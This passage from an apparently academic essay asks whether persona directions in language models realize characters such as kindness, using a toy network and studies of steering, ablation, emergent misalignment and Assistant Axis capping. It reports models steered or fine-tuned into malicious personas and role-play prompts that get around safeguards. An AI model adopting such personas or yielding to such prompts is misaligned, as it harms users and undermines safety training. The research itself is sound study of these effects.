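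Whether a state is enough to produce a character, rather than just one cause of it, is often a matter of degree, because models choose their words partly at random and researchers average over many replies. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, one "evil" vector raised a model's average score for evil from 1.5 to 12.7 on a scale of 100. The increase was very unlikely to be chance, so the vector did cause evil replies, but with an average that low, most replies can't have been very evil. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness raised the average score from 13.0 to 96.8. Nearly every reply must have sounded nervous, which is much better evidence that the steered state was enough, at least for the questions asked.

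OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b refuses to write the examples of "evil" behaviour that the usual method of finding an "evil" vector requires. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) therefore took the vector from a variant trained to put finishing a task ahead of honesty and consent, and added it to the original model. The average score reached 61.6 on a 100-point scale, with a spread of 44.4. A spread that large means that most replies scored near one end or the other, so the middling average combined two very different kinds of reply. In the remaining refusals, the model's written reasoning moved towards something harmful and then returned to its safety policy. So the vector caused evil replies, but other parts of the network could still override it.

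### What each account asks of steering

On the flat account, the added state has to fill the character's whole role. Kindness is a pattern of responses, so a model steered toward kindness has to comfort someone who is upset, refuse a request for mockery, and give ordinary help when someone asks for a recipe. A model that offers condolences to everyone would score highly for comforting words without filling this role. The test inputs should also be new, because a direction may reflect something specific to the questions that researchers used to find it.

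The dimensioned account asks less of the added state, which only has to be one member of a set that is jointly sufficient for the character. But it also asks for an explanation of how the members' contributions combine, and a successful steering experiment doesn't provide one. Zeng and colleagues' tests of pairs of vectors show why this is a real demand. They took 19 traits, such as humorous, sarcastic and optimistic, and added every possible pair of vectors to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at layer 20. Of the 171 pairs:

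- 64 left both traits strong,
- 67 left one trait strong while the other fell by more than 20 points compared with steering for it alone, and
- 40 weakened both traits by more than 20 points.

If contributions to a character simply added up, combinations would not fail so often. But two vectors also push the activations further than one, which might disrupt the model whatever the vectors stand for. Zeng and colleagues did not add random vectors of the same length to check for this.

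On the subset account, steering has to confer all of the character's powers. A vector that produces comforting but not refusals confers only part of the character. Side effects don't rule out realization, because a realizer is supposed to have powers that the realized property lacks. In *PERSONA*, the vector for nervousness also raised the average carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2, but on this account that is no reason to deny that the steered state realizes nervousness.

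Mutual manipulability requires only that steering change what the model does, so even the 11-point rise in evil could count in favour of a direction. But Craver and colleagues' matching requirement adds that steered activations should stay within the range that ordinary inputs produce. Under this requirement, the stronger dose in the toy network no longer counts in the direction's favour.

| Account | What steering has to do | Does adding 1 pass? | Does adding 1.4 pass? |
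|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Fill the character's whole role | No, the network still mocks people | Yes, if y counts as background |
| Dimensioned | Complete a jointly sufficient set, with an explanation | No, the set is still insufficient | Yes, and the rules supply the explanation |
| Subset | Confer every power of the character | No, it doesn't confer the refusals | Only if one compares token powers |
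| Mutual manipulability | Change the behaviour within the normal range | Yes, for comforting | No, x is above the prompted value of 1.2 |

In the last row, adding 1.4 gives the network its character with x at 1.6 and y at −0.6, a state that the caring prompt never produces. On the other accounts, which allow multiple realization, this state can realize the character while the network is in it. But it doesn't follow that the same state realizes the character of an unsteered assistant.

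### The persona vectors of Chen and colleagues

Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, by Runjin Chen and colleagues, covered seven traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, used it as a guide to which layers to steer. They chose layer 20 of Qwen's 28 layers for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination. In Llama, they chose layer 16 for both.

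Chen and colleagues' pipeline tests each direction on 20 new questions. The steered model answers each question ten times, and a second language model rates the answers for the trait and for coherence (Heyman and Vandeputte 2026, *Steer Like the LLM*). Using new questions partly meets the flat account's requirement of new inputs. But the questions, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, are meant to bring out the trait, so they don't show whether a steered model behaves normally when the trait isn't called for.

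Beckmann and Butlin report that adding a vector induced the trait and subtracting the vector suppressed it. This supports the claim that steering causes the trait. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to predict how further training would change a model's personality. That is a good reason to monitor projections, but it doesn't support any of the three claims about steering, because a projection can predict a change without contributing to it.

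Whether the steered state is enough for the trait depends on how much loss of coherence one accepts. Heyman and Vandeputte ran Chen and colleagues' code on three models and averaged the scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They first adjusted the steering strength until the replies had a coherence score of 80, then until they were as coherent as those of a model prompted to show the trait.

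| Model | Steered, coherence of 80 | Steered, as coherent as when prompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.1 | 28.9 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 30.2 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8 | 34.8 | 71.6 |

Adding one of these vectors at one layer was far from enough to produce the trait when replies stayed as coherent as ordinary prompted ones. This was partly a problem with the method, since the scores rose to 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6 when Heyman and Vandeputte instead trained vectors for every layer to reproduce the activations that prompts cause. A defender of persona directions could therefore say that a trait's realizer is a pattern of projections across many layers, and that changing one layer was not a fair test.

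Steering is hard to match to a prompt because a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. For sycophancy in the smallest model, steering a single layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than they were without steering, though later layers partly corrected this. So a steered model can give the right sort of reply even when some of its activations along the way are quite different from those that normally lead to it.

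Steering can also harm a model's general ability, which matters because the character in question belongs to a working assistant. In later work, Chen and Andy Arditi recommended *preventative steering*, in which developers add a trait's vector while training a model on data that would instil the trait, then remove the vector after training. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the weights should not have to change to produce it. They favoured this method because it preserves scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Tang and colleagues confirmed that varying the strength of preventative steering changed MMLU scores by at most 2.1 percentage points in any one series of tests.

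Other behaviour changed much more. Preventative steering with a hallucination vector cut the success rate of harmful requests from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama, and from 72.3% to 4.4% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, yet both models still scored over 75% for hallucination. Each figure comes from a single training run. The results also concern what a model learns when the vector is added during training, not the effect of adding it to a trained model. But they show that a steady MMLU score is poor evidence that a vector affects only the trait it is named after.

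Kindness is hard to test by adding a direction because most assistants are already kind. Zeng and colleagues classified 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, calling a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. Empathy, patience and gentleness were natural in both models. Making a model that already comforts people do so slightly more can't show that the added state is enough for kindness. A better test would start with a model that has lost its kindness.

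### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

Models can lose their usual character through emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior learned from narrow training spreads to unrelated conversations. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Jan Betley discovered this by chance. He had trained a model to write insecure code for another experiment, and when he asked it about its alignment, it replied that it was misaligned.

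Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained each copy of the model on 6,000 requests paired with bad answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. Then they asked the copies 44 unrelated questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

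To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they call latents, at GPT-4o's middle layer. Each latent has a direction. They narrowed these down in steps:

1. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation on the test questions rose after bad training, and kept the top 1,000.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at the same strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
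3. They steered with each of the 40 at a range of strengths, and used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
4. They kept the ten latents that then controlled misalignment most strongly.

Adding any of the ten latents made the original GPT-4o more misaligned, and subtracting them made the badly trained copies less misaligned. Wang and colleagues chose these latents partly for their effects on the same 44 questions, so the results probably overstate the effect of a typical latent. But adding and subtracting had opposite effects, and the results held across several badly trained models, which is strong evidence that steering with these latents causes misaligned behaviour.

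Latent 10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", was the most powerful. In the training text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters, and adding it makes GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. It also activates on prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by telling the model to play a lawless character. Its peak activation separated these prompts from harmless ones with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

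But some activation of the toxic persona is not enough for the character. When 5% of the training data was bad, latent 10 was clearly more active, but the copies still scored zero for misalignment. They became misaligned only when the share of bad data reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. This could mean that the activation has to pass a threshold, as x does in the toy network, or that the character also requires other changes.

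Looking at different kinds of bad behaviour separately gives better evidence for the second possibility. Adding latent 10 led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while adding a latent for sarcasm and satire did lead to factual errors. The badly trained copies had their own mixtures of these behaviours, none of which matched what any single latent produced. On the flat and subset accounts, this counts against identifying the character of an emergently misaligned model with the activation of one latent.

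The dimensioned account fits these results more easily, since several latents could each contribute part of the character. For example, models trained on obviously bad advice gave more absurd or satirical answers than models trained on subtly bad advice, and a latent for sarcasm in fiction was also more active in the first group. But Wang and colleagues say that they don't yet understand how the latents interact with each other and with the input, and a dimensioned explanation would have to describe those interactions.

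A December 2025 follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, comes closer to testing for good character. It examined the latents whose activation fell most after bad training. The latent that fell most responds strongly to the marker that opens an assistant's reply. Adding it back was enough to reduce both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every misaligned model. But an assistant can avoid malicious answers without being kind, and the test did not measure kindness or other parts of the assistant's character.

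### Prompts and training are sufficient too

A system prompt seems to cause a character rather than realize it, even when the prompt is sufficient for the character in a given network. Sufficiency alone therefore doesn't seem to make a persona direction a realizer either. If it did, a prompt would often be a better candidate than a direction, since prompts produced the traits far more reliably than single-layer steering at the same coherence in Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison.

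Training can also be enough to change a model's persona. Training on six thousand pieces of bad advice makes GPT-4o malicious, and Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to make a misaligned copy behave well again. Beckmann and Butlin point out that training can do the same thing as steering, since some training methods can learn to add a constant vector b to the residual stream. If b = αv, where v is a persona direction, the trained model is in the same state that steering would have put it in. Training then causes the raised projection onto v, and the raised projection is the candidate realizer.

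The distinction between causing a character and realizing it also applies to steering. Adding a vector is a cause of the character, just as a prompt is, while the resulting state might realize it. A steering experiment varies the intervention and observes the behaviour, so it doesn't establish which resulting state realizes the character. It could be the altered projection at the steered layer, something later layers compute from it, or the keys and values the model stores along the way.

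One could narrow this down by steering a model for the first few replies of a conversation and then stopping. If the character disappeared at once, that would suggest it depended on the current projection. If the character continued, the steering must have caused a more lasting state, such as stored keys and values or the words already in the transcript. In Beckmann and Butlin's experiment with "Aura", editing the stored keys and values changed the persona without changing the text, which gives some reason to expect that the character would partly continue.

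### Different vectors with similar effects

Very different vectors can produce the same behaviour, which makes it harder to argue from steering that one particular direction realizes a character. Here are two vectors that one could add to the toy network when it has no prompt:

- (−1.8, 2.6), which brings x to 1.2 and y to 2.4
- (2.6, 1.8), which brings x to 3.2 and y to −1.6

The vectors are at right angles to each other, but each gives the network both of its dispositions.

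Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this problem is unavoidable. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the activations affect the model's score for each possible next token. For small amounts of steering,

change in scores ≈ αJv

Now suppose there is a vector v₀ that has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

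J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. Multiples of v₀ work too, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The algebra is correct, but J depends on the prompt. For the equivalence to hold in general, v₀ would have to make no difference on any prompt. A direction that is idle when someone asks about the weather may matter when someone is upset, just as y in the toy network matters only when someone asks for mockery. Activations on 200 prompts varied along relatively few dimensions, and from this Venkatesh and Kurapath infer that many directions are idle. But a model might still respond to changes along the dimensions those prompts didn't use, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge they haven't shown that the unused directions are the same as the idle ones.

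They also tested the idea on five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They steered with v, then with v plus a random vector of length one at right angles to it, and used automatic classifiers to score the replies for the trait. The scores differed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below 0.2, the usual cutoff for a negligible effect. In a second test, they compared v with a vector extracted by a different method. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions, but steering with them produced trait scores that differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

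Trait scores are a coarse measure, though. Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured effects on the model's scores for the next token, using a random vector as long as v. Adding it to v changed those scores by 54% to 105% as much as the original steering had. They treat this as further evidence of equivalence, because replacing v with a random vector changed the scores even more. The ratio of the first change to the second was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen. But replacing a vector with an unrelated one of equal length moves the activations about √2 times as far as adding one at right angles, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 if the model responded equally to every direction. The experiments support the conclusion that different vectors can produce similar trait scores, but they don't show that the vectors have the same effects.

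Other research also supports the modest conclusion. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared a vector built to control sycophancy with vectors for roles such as a skeptic. The role vectors affected sycophancy almost as much, although their cosine similarity to the sycophancy vector was below 0.17, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, vectors from very early in training had a similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining, but they still steered the finished model.

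Such results may mean that the vectors produce the behaviour by different routes, in which case a trait may have several realizers within a single model. Or the vectors may share a small component that produces most of the effect. *Playing Devil's Advocate* warns that even a small component can have a large effect later in the network, so two vectors being nearly at right angles doesn't show that they work differently. The toy network's two vectors are at right angles, but both raise x.

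Every account of realization allows a property to have more than one realizer, so non-uniqueness doesn't refute the claim that a projection realizes a character. But it does mean that we can't conclude that the projection onto v realizes the character just because adding v produces it. To choose between the two interpretations, researchers could add each vector separately and compare the activations in later layers. If different vectors led to the same later state, that state would be a better candidate for the realizer than the projection onto any one of them.

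Finer tests of behaviour would also help, because two vectors with the same overall score may give a model different characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracted "evil" vectors from descriptions of a character, from dialogue and from stories. Each vector made the model more evil, but they brought out different aspects of evil.

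## What removing a persona direction would have to show

If a persona direction realizes a model's kindness, one might expect the kindness to disappear when researchers ablate the direction. Multiple realization makes this less simple. "The projection is necessary for the character" could mean any of these:

- No system could have the character without it.
- This model could never have the character without it.
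- In this conversation, the model would lack the character if someone removed the projection at this layer and kept everything else the same.

Every account of realization allows other systems to have a character by other means. A single model may also have more than one way of being kind, so it could be kind without the projection in another conversation. The narrower claim that the model needed the projection to be kind in one particular conversation is still worth testing. If true, it would make the projection an INUS condition, a necessary part of the particular sufficient condition present in that conversation.

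Nobody can keep everything else the same, because the projection affects the reply only by changing later layers. If a researcher froze all of those layers, no ablation would have any effect. Ordinary ablation leaves the rest of the activation vector at that layer unchanged and lets everything later respond. If a later component seems to make up for the loss, the researcher can repeat the experiment with only that component frozen.

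### Two ablations of the toy network

The toy network comforts upset users if x is at least 1 and declines to mock people if x + y is at least 1. It has both dispositions when x is 1.2, whether y is 0 or 1.1. Ablating v sets x to 0, which removes both dispositions if y is 0 but only the disposition to comfort upset users if y is 1.1.

| State before ablation | x + y before | x + y after | Still comforts? | Still declines to mock? |
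|---|---|---|---|---|
| x at 1.2, y at 0 | 1.2 | 0 | No | No |
| x at 1.2, y at 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 | No | Yes |

With y at 1.1, a researcher could also set y to 0 and leave x unchanged. The sum would then be 1.2, and the network would still refuse to mock people. Removing only x or only y therefore makes the removed one look irrelevant to the refusals, and a researcher would have to remove both to see that the refusals depend on them.

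Removing x weakens the network's refusals to mock people, even though it still refuses. With x at 1.2, y would have to fall by more than 1.3 before the network stopped refusing, but without x a fall of 0.2 is enough. Researchers who only record whether a behaviour survives the removal would miss this, but they could detect it by measuring how large a change is needed to stop the behaviour.

On the flat account, ablation should leave the character's role unfilled unless something else fills it. If the role were only to decline mockery, the filler could be the property of having x + y at least 1. Ablating v doesn't remove that property when y is 1.1, so the survival of the refusals is evidence against the claim that having x at least 1 is the only filler, but not against the claim that having x + y at least 1 is the filler.

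On the dimensioned account, an explanation must predict what ablation will do. Here, x supplies 1.2 of the 2.3, so removing x should end the comforting and leave the refusals barely intact. A disposition that survives ablation counts against the account only if the explanation implied that it would disappear.

On the subset account, the projection has to contribute to every power the character has, so ablating the direction should at least weaken all of the character's dispositions. If the model still refuses after ablation, it remains unclear whether x and y had both contributed to a single power to decline or had each conferred a separate one.

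Craver and colleagues treat ablation as an experiment in which someone inhibits a component while the input is present. The model stops comforting people when x is removed, which is evidence that x is a component of comforting. It still refuses requests, but this doesn't settle whether x is a component of refusing, because Craver and colleagues count a part as irrelevant only if changing the part doesn't change the behavior and changing the behavior doesn't change the part.

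### How much an ablation removes

Craver and colleagues' matching requirement is a problem for setting a projection to zero. Without its caring prompt, the toy network has x at 0.2, and with the prompt x is 1.2. Neither condition produces a value of 0. The share of the difference that an ablation removes, when it sets x to a value c, is

(1.2 − c) / (1.2 − 0.2)

Setting x to 0.2 removes 100% of the difference, and setting it to 0 removes 120%. With real activations, the excess could be much larger. If a projection averaged 31.2 with a character and 30.2 without it, setting the projection to zero would remove 31.2 times the difference and put the model in a state far from any that either condition produces.

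*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes this point about ablation in general. It places interventions on a scale where +1 is a component's value in the intact model, −1 is its value on a contrasting prompt, and 0 is halfway between. Setting the component to zero, or to its average over a dataset, puts it at an uncontrolled point on this scale, which can vary by prompt. In the toy network, setting it to zero puts it at −1.4. For a persona direction, it would be more informative to set the projection to its average without the character, and to try several values between that average and the intact value.

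### Backups and counterweights

With y at 1.1, the toy network has a second source of refusals that is always active. A backup might instead become active only after the ablation. Suppose y is normally 0, but a later part of the network raises it to 1.1 whenever x falls below 0.5. Ablating v would then leave the refusals in place, even though they depended on x alone before the ablation. Setting y to 0 in the intact network would change nothing, since y is already 0.

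Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that no measurement of single components in an intact model can be guaranteed to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their remedy is to remove the main components first and see how much more each candidate then matters:

score = (effect of removing the candidate once the main components are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

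In the toy network, removing y after x has been removed lowers x + y by 1.1, while removing y from the intact network doesn't change the sum. The score for y is therefore 1.1.

Gong and colleagues' main example is a small model, GPT-2, completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads play a large part in supplying "Mary". The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is 2.57 on a logarithmic scale, and ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues' score identified the eight compensating heads with an accuracy of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665.

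Ahmad and colleagues doubt that such components switch on at all. They think the apparent backups are *counterweights*, which push against the main signal in the intact model and push less when it weakens. In the toy network, a counterweight could set y to

y = 1.1 − (11/12)x

The counterweight gives the same values as the backup when x is 1.2 (y is 0) and when x is 0 (y is 1.1), so a complete ablation can't distinguish them, but a partial one that leaves x at 0.6 can. With a backup, y is still 0, so x + y is 0.6 and the network mocks people. With a counterweight, y is already 0.55, so the sum is 1.15 and the network declines.

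Ahmad and colleagues ran graded experiments like this on four models judging whether statements were true or false. Of the 81 directions they tested that the main signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to changes in that signal, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2's name-completion task, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded this way, and all seven were counterweights. Graded responses are better evidence than a single deletion, so their explanation seems more likely for those heads.

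Neither study concerned characters, but the difference between a dormant backup and a counterweight would matter to a dimensioned explanation of a character. If a dormant backup takes over after an ablation, the character has different realizers before and after. A counterweight already affects the intact network, so its negative contribution belongs in the explanation of the character before the ablation.

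### General damage and lost preconditions

A behaviour can also disappear for reasons that have little to do with its realizer. A model may stop showing kindness because it now produces gibberish, or because it has lost a precondition for doing so, such as the ability to write English.

Preconditions can be harder to spot when they concern characters themselves. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT when it answered as the default assistant, when it played one of four personas (including a factory robot and a dog named Poppy), and when it wrote stories. Among the features selected at three layers, the personas shared 30, 44 and 24 with the assistant, while the stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. They conclude that the personas keep a core of features associated with the assistant. If so, removing part of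 that core might disrupt Poppy as well as the assistant, so the disruption to the assistant would not show that the part had realized its particular character.

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations with controls, most commonly by ablating a random direction. Jalal-Kamali used 50 test items to fit a direction for a Llama model's tendency to derail under pressure, ablated it on 50 other items, then swapped the two halves and repeated the procedure. Derailments fell from 21 to 9 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction of the same length instead resulted in 19 and 23 derailments, respectively.

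Equal length doesn't make the two ablations comparable, though. What matters is how far the ablation moves the activations, which is the size of the projection it removes. For a random direction u in a stream with n dimensions, that is typically about

‖h‖ / √n

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector. With 4,096 dimensions, ablating a random direction moves the activations by about 1/64 of their length. A persona direction may carry a much larger share, so the random ablation may be harmless simply because it is small. A fairer control would move the activations just as far in a random direction:

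h′ = h − (h · v)u

A second useful control is to remove a different meaningful direction. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a direction for authority greatly reduced models' tendency to defer to authoritative sources, while removing the Assistant Axis did not. The deference therefore doesn't seem to be a by-product of the assistant's persona.

Tests of general ability help detect damage. In an experiment, *Steering at the Source* prompted Qwen2.5-7B to show a trait, then set to zero the attention heads that contributed most to it. The trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and scores on the knowledge test MMLU held steady. Removing random heads did not have this effect. This is good evidence against general damage, but a knowledge test can't show whether the model has lost something it needs to play characters. Researchers would have to check whether the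 model can still play a pirate or a cruel critic after its kindness is removed. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) comes closer to this by testing a permanently edited model in new contexts that call for the removed persona and in contexts that call for its counterpart.

It is also necessary to check that the direction is really gone. *The Pain Axis* (2026) removes a direction for pain by editing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

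W′ = W − vvᵀW

No edited matrix can then add anything along v. The researchers still measured the projection at every layer as the model wrote, and they included a random direction among their nine conditions. They also point out that if pain affects a model only in ways that already don't show in its text, removing the direction won't visibly change anything. More generally, ablation can't reduce a behaviour that the model wasn't showing.

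### Ablating misalignment directions

Researchers can try to remove the unwanted character that appears in emergent misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained all the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice and tested it on eight questions unrelated to medicine. They ablated several directions and used 800 replies per condition in the main comparison.

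| Direction ablated | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
| The model's own, at the most effective layers | 9.8% |
| The model's own, at every layer | 3.1%, with some loss of coherence |
| Random | About 22% |
| One built with Chen and colleagues' method, at its most effective layers | 27.3% |

Ablating a direction from a model trained on insecure code also failed to remove the misalignment. The results support a narrow claim of necessity, which is how Drake and Eberstadt interpret them. Some of this model's misalignment depended on its own direction, but nearly half remained when they ablated that direction without harming coherence.

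Adding the direction built with Chen and colleagues' method made three related models misaligned, but ablating it did not make this model behave better. Adding a direction can therefore produce a character even if a particular model doesn't already use that direction to produce it. We would expect this if misalignment has more than one realizer, but the ablation was a weak test because the best layers for ablating this direction included only the network's last.

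In 2025, Soligo and colleagues studied whether different versions of a model share a misalignment direction. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the team took a direction from a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained with a very small add-on to its weights. The team steered the original model with this direction, then removed it from the version it came from and from two others trained separately. If removing the direction reduces misalignment in all three versions, that would be evidence that they depend on something in common. It wouldn't show that misaligned models in general need that direction, because all three started with the same weights.

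How much separately trained versions share seems to depend on the model and the measure. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They first rescaled the activations to discount similarities that most directions share. The highest cosine similarity was then 0.27, between code and medicine, and the others were between 0.03 and 0.12. Nadaf used a different measure on the 14-billion-parameter model and found that training on medical, financial and sports advice had shifted the activations in nearly the same direction, with an index of 0.90.

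### Forming a character and keeping it

Nadaf also removed a small set of persona directions at two different times. Removing them throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned replies from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the persona directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about 36% of its misalignment, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%.

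The experiment during training shows that those directions were necessary for the model to *acquire* the character under that training. This doesn't show that they realize the character, just as a factory can be necessary for making a mousetrap without realizing the trap's ability to catch mice. Only the experiment on the finished model tests whether the character depends on the directions now, and there the effect was much smaller. Nadaf says the rest of the misalignment might use other routes, or ablation might be a weaker intervention at that stage.

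Even the result during training is ambiguous, because the model also stopped learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on. Bad advice and misalignment were scored on the same scale, so these are not independent findings. But the intervention may have removed the model's capacity to represent any bad character, which misalignment would require. The removed directions overlapped with the Assistant Axis, but they were not just the assistant's. In a separate test, removing only the part at right angles to that axis still prevented the misalignment.

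Training can also counteract an intervention. Drake and Eberstadt pushed the 32-billion-parameter model away from their misalignment direction, rather than removing the direction, while training the model on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned replies rose from an average of 19.2% to 28.4%, and in a 7-billion-parameter model it rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. Random pushes did not raise it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated by moving the model further along the direction. Editing weights after training can fail too. Nadaf tried to remove the persona directions from the weights, but the edited model became misaligned at the same steering strength as before. When Nadaf extracted the directions from the edited model, about 97% of them lay in the space that the edit was supposed to clear.

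### The Assistant Axis in both directions

Lu and colleagues studied the Assistant, a character that developers want to keep. They derived the Assistant Axis from 275 roles and steered Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in both directions along it.

The experiment on steering models away from the assistant used 50 roles that the models normally play while still identifying as AI, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Steering made the models more likely to claim to be someone else. As a debugger, Qwen introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose.

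Lu and colleagues also tested steering towards the assistant, using 1,100 prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona willing to help with something harmful. Without steering, between 65.3% and 88.5% of replies were harmful, depending on the model. Steering reduced the harmful share significantly, usually because the model redirected the conversation to something harmless instead of refusing.

They also tracked the projection through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, in which another language model played the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models mostly stayed near the assistant's end when helping with code or writing, although Gemma drifted somewhat in writing tasks. The models drifted away from that end in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in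 the projection during the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply.

We can't tell from a low projection which character has replaced the assistant. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and then made a harmful request. *Angel* and *demon* were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon complied more often. Across roles, distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful replies (0.39 to 0.52).

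### Why capping is not ablation

In terms of the projection x, the rule for activation capping amounts to

x′ = max(x, τ)

where τ is the threshold. Ablation always sets x′ to 0. The next table compares them in the toy network, with τ at 1.2.

| State | Without intervention | Capped | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| x at 1.2, y at 0 | Both dispositions | Both | Neither |
| x drifts to 0.2, y stays at 0 | Neither | Both | Neither |
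| x drifts to 0.2, y drifts to −0.6 | Neither | Comforts only | Neither |

Capping is closer to steering than to ablation, because it only supplies x where x is missing. If capping succeeds, it shows that restoring x is enough for the character with the rest of the network's state unchanged. It can't show that the character needs x, because it doesn't remove x from a network that has the character.

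Capping tests a different claim of necessity, that a model's projection must fall below τ for the model to leave the character. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections from 912,000 recorded responses. This value was close to the default assistant's average, so capping probably alters many tokens in ordinary conversations too. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, and the best results came from layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

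With these settings, capping reduced harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60% (Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%). Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. In one simulated conversation, the ordinary Llama's reply endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model's reply identified the wish as a sign of serious distress.

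So for more than half of the harmful replies, the fall in the projection seems to have been necessary, given everything else in those conversations. But over 40% of the harmful replies remained even though capping held the projection at or above τ in those layers, so a normal projection is not enough to keep a model harmless. Capping also didn't always restore the whole character. When a prompt told Qwen to be a broker of insider information, the capped model still accepted the role but steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused.

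To test whether the assistant's character requires the projection, researchers could take a model that is behaving normally and set its projection, in the same layers, to the average for the other roles. Steering models away from the assistant is close to this experiment, and it did make them lose some of the assistant's usual behaviour. But it also pushed them into new characters, so it is hard to separate the effect of removing one character from the effect of adding another.

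Drift may also involve more than one direction, as in the last row of the table. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models partway through long coding sessions. When asked for a favourite programming language, a model that would normally disclaim preferences might choose Python. The size of this effect varied greatly depending on which language model scored the answers. Steering the activations along one axis did not restore the usual assistant-like answers, but a short reminder in the conversation largely did. The reminder could have changed the stored keys and values and many directions at once, much as the toy network's caring prompt changes both x and y.

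## Whether steering confers the causal powers of a character

A model steered towards kindness could score highly for kindness just by sounding warm. The subset account suggests a stricter test, because it holds that a state realizes a character only if it has all of the character's causal powers. Researchers would list what a network with the character can do, then check whether the steered model does each of these things in circumstances that call for it.

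### Two lists of powers

A list of adjectives isn't enough, because what a model can do depends on the circumstances. Here is an invented list for a kind assistant, with a column for the imitation each item should exclude.

| Circumstances | What a kind assistant does | What a model with only a kind style might do |
|---|---|---|
| A user's dog has died | Responds to that loss | Uses the same warm phrases with everyone |
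| A user wants to mock a classmate | Declines | Writes the mockery in a gentle tone |
| The assistant has to divide money with a stranger | Shares it | Praises sharing and keeps most of the money |
| A user says the kindness is an act | Stays kind | Drops it |

Researchers should list the character's causal powers before they steer the model, since otherwise they could drop any items it fails. They also need many prompts for each item and, for comparison, an unsteered model that has the character. If that model refuses 95% of requests for mockery and the steered one refuses 60%, the steered one has only a weaker form of this power.

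A missing power counts against realization, but an extra one doesn't. A pocketknife with a corkscrew can still do everything a plain knife can, but one without a blade can't. The comparison for the toy network is as follows.

| State | Comforts? | Declines to mock? | Also does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring prompt (x at 1.2, y at 0) | Yes | Yes | Prints "1.2" | Nothing missing |
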